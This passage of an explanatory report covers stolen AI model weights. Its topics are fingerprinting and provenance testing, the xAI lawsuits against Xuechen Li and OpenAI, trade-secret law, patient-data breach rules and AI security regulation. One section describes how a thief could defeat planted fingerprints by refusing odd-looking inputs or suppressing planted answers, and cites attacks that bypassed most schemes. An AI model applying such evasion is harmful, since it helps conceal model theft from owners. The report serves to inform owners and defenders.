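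Recent tests conflict on how well planted fingerprints survive fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely removed Chain&Hash, an older method. *DNF* (2026) found the same for HashChain, which appears to be the same method under another name. But Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses rare tokens as its secret inputs, still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning in *DNF* and was unreliable in *KinGuard*. Heavier training may explain the difference, since *KinGuard* used up to 52,000 examples and *DNF* used 5,000 from each of two datasets.

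A thief may also merge the stolen model with another one of the same design by blending their weights. *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint worked nearly 100% of the time after researchers merged the marked model with one specialised in mathematics. The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) also resists merging but fades as fine-tuning continues. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning, including on medical conversations, and the fingerprints also survived compression. Each of these papers reports good results for a method it introduces, so independent tests would be more convincing.

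These tests mostly imitate a thief who adapts the model for ordinary use. A thief who suspects a fingerprint can do more, because they control the model's inputs and outputs. They could, for example, refuse odd-looking inputs or suppress answers that look planted. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks tailored to particular fingerprinting schemes that completely bypassed most of those schemes while keeping the model useful. Planted fingerprints are therefore good at catching careless thieves, but failing to detect one doesn't show that a model wasn't stolen.

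### Statistical fingerprints and false matches

An owner can look for a statistical fingerprint even after a theft, because it uses the model's natural behaviour. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same prompts to the original and the suspect, counts how often they produce the same token, and checks whether the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than unrelated control models do. The controls should resemble the suspect, since any two models that write Python code for French speakers will often agree. For the chest classifier, good controls would be other hospitals' classifiers built on ResNet-50. Shared mistakes would be better evidence than shared correct answers, since any good classifier gives correct answers.

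*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's outputs reflect the order in which the original model was trained on its data. If they do, the suspect model is unlikely to be independent of the original. The test gives exact probabilities, but it requires either a great deal of output from the suspect model or several retrained models.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only 200 responses per model. It makes small spelling changes to a few questions and compares how each model's answers change. The researchers tested 13 original models against 149 others, some derived from the originals and some unrelated. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated models, the method caught 40.3% of the derived ones. A method with access to the models' internals caught 63.4%.

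A 1% false-match rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how many innocent models the owner tests. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 models online, of which 10 are copies:

- True matches: 10 × 0.403 = 4.03
- False matches: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9
- Share of matches that are real: 4.03 / (4.03 + 9.9) = 29%

About seven in ten of the flagged models would not be copies. The test is much more useful when the owner already has reason to suspect a particular company. If copying is 50% likely because one of the owner's former employees downloaded the weights before joining that company, a match raises the probability to about 98%. A failed match lowers it only to about 38%, because the test misses most copies. The false-match rate may be higher than 1% for models unlike those in the benchmark.

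### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

An owner needs more than technical evidence in court. xAI's two suits over its Grok chatbot concern source code and training methods rather than weights, but they show how an owner can have a strong case against a former employee and still lose against the company that recruited him.

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, among other things. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, relying on his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

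Judge Rita Lin quickly granted most of what xAI sought against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), dated 2 September, required him to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that this made xAI's case against OpenAI harder, because Li never started work there and so couldn't use xAI's secrets in the job.

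xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left for its rival. It filed an expanded complaint in October, which Lin dismissed in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. Lin refused because a company should investigate before it sues (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

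The next version of the complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that complaint on 15 June 2026 without allowing another amendment. The court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* explains that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, so OpenAI's request for a presentation didn't show that the company had encouraged Li to reveal secrets.

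xAI also relied on the word "confidential" on the first page of Li's slides. Lin found other plausible explanations. Li might have used the slides only as notes, or OpenAI's engineers might have thought the label referred to his agreement to keep the recruitment private. They might also have taken the material for sensitive information that wasn't a trade secret. Li's refusal to answer questions could suggest that he had disclosed secrets, but not that OpenAI knew it.

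Even proof that OpenAI knew would not have been enough. Lin held that acquiring a trade secret requires active conduct, so passively receiving or merely possessing one doesn't count.

On 13 July, xAI gave notice of an appeal and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To get the fees, OpenAI must show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI lost.

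Three days earlier, Apple had sued OpenAI, making the kind of allegations that xAI's case lacked. Apple claims that a former engineer used an Apple laptop he had kept to download confidential files, and that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring designs and prototypes to interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. A plaintiff in a hiring case can also win an injunction before trial. In April 2026, in a case between two AI data companies, a judge barred the defendants from using information they had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring the other company's employee (Mealey's' *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026).

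### What an owner must show under trade-secret law

The main US law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An owner must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the accused acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Confidential weights should easily meet the first requirement.

The owner needs records showing that it took the protective measures. xAI told the court that it limited access to Grok's code, required a second login factor, restricted outside transfers and made departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted everything. A hospital that left its classifier in a registry with no login would struggle to make a similar case. Wide circulation of the model online may also weaken the hospital's case, because the weights may no longer be secret.

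In July 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the accused company had to prove others could have discovered the secrets lawfully (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). Owners who sue in the western states this court covers should therefore be ready to show that competitors could not easily have worked out the information themselves.

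The act allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it was made. This makes copying a model by querying it a difficult case, because a customer can lawfully buy the model's answers. The owner has a stronger argument if the customer used false accounts or broke the contract terms. But courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation violates the act, as the lawyer Sarah Tishler told *The New York Times* in June (Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). The US agencies' September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation didn't change the law.

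Proving that a rival used stolen code is hard because nobody can easily trace one file's influence on a finished model. Tishler suggests looking at how quickly the rival developed its product. In a 2019 case, the self-driving company WeRide persuaded a court partly because a competitor had demonstrated advanced abilities only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. Such rapid progress is now weaker evidence because AI companies improve so quickly.

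Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen code, because a rival that runs them is running the owner's model. A strong fingerprint match would be evidence of use, which xAI never had. The owner would still have to show that the rival knew, or should have known, that the model was stolen. This could be difficult if the rival had bought it from a supplier that seemed honest.

In criminal trade-secret cases against individuals, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner, as they did in convicting Linwei Ding. They don't have to prove that a rival used the secrets.

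### When stolen weights count as patient data

The theft of a medical model may also oblige the hospital to notify patients. In Europe, this depends on whether the weights are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal training data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it.

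The Board wants regulators to consider every method reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have access. A hospital that called its classifier anonymous because doctors could only query it would therefore have to reassess that claim after a theft. The highly exposed patients in the *Nature* audit would make the claim harder to defend.

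Hamburg's data-protection regulator had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper on large language models. It argued that these models store fragments of words and the relationships between them, not information about identifiable people. On this view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, although handling users' questions and the model's answers still could. Stealing the weights alone would therefore not be a personal data breach.

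Hamburg's position fits the models trained on German discharge summaries, because those models rarely put a real patient's name in the right place. It is much harder to apply to the model trained on Yale New Haven's records, because that model reproduced thousands of identifiers. The Board's case-by-case test handles both results better. The Board's opinion also carries more weight with Europe's regulators, though courts don't have to follow it.

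The US privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) were written for health records and don't mention model weights. They protect health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so. A hospital that properly removed the identifying details before training can argue that the weights contain no protected information. That argument is weaker if it trained a language model on complete patient notes.

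When someone improperly obtains protected information, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must consider how easily someone could identify the patients, who gained access to the data, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If the stolen model is a chest classifier trained on X-rays without names, the hospital may be able to show this, because membership inference works only if the thief already has at least part of a patient's record. If the model repeats names and diagnoses, it would be safer to notify the patients.

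An intruder who reaches the weights has often reached the X-rays too. The hospital then has to report the stolen images, whatever the legal status of the weights.

### Who must be told, and when

| Rule | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data-protection regulator | 72 hours after the hospital becomes aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR | Patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
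| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | National cybersecurity authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice, for significant incidents |
| HIPAA | Patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| HIPAA | US health department | Within the same 60 days for 500 or more patients, otherwise within 60 days after the end of the year |
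| HIPAA | Local news media | Within 60 days, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state |

State laws can set shorter deadlines. California gives licensed hospitals 15 business days to tell the patient and the state health department. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. The 72-hour deadline applies unless EU lawmakers adopt that change.

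Suppliers that process patient data must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay under the GDPR and within 60 days under HIPAA. A hospital that wants to hear sooner needs a shorter deadline in its contract. Good encryption can remove the duty to notify patients if the thief doesn't have the key, which is another reason to store the key away from the backup.

### Security rules for medical AI

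In the United States, Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for medical devices since March 2023. It covers new applications to the FDA for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, provide updates, and list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information.

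None of this specifically requires a manufacturer to prevent the theft of weights. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model theft and data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should address, but guidance isn't binding. A hospital that builds a classifier only for its own patients may never submit an application. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

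The EU's AI Act has a more direct rule that doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must cover poisoned data, altered models, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Many medical AI products will count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them. The rule was due to apply to these products from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay it to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the general security requirements in the EU's medical-device law.

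### Rules for the largest models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must adequately protect the models and the machines that hold them. The act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

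A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to meet these duties. Companies that signed its safety chapter promise to report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law lets each company choose its level of protection, but a company that breaks its published commitments can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

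SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company whose best model was stolen without anyone being hurt might therefore have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office but not to California.

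The US government has withdrawn its only export control written specifically for weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to send the unpublished weights of the most powerful models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) to most countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. General export controls can still apply, for example if a company sends technology to a restricted buyer or knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme.

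The withdrawn rule would have done little to stop a thief, who would be breaking the law anyway. It would mainly have restricted where companies could store their own weights abroad, which would have limited the number of foreign data centres from which someone could steal them.
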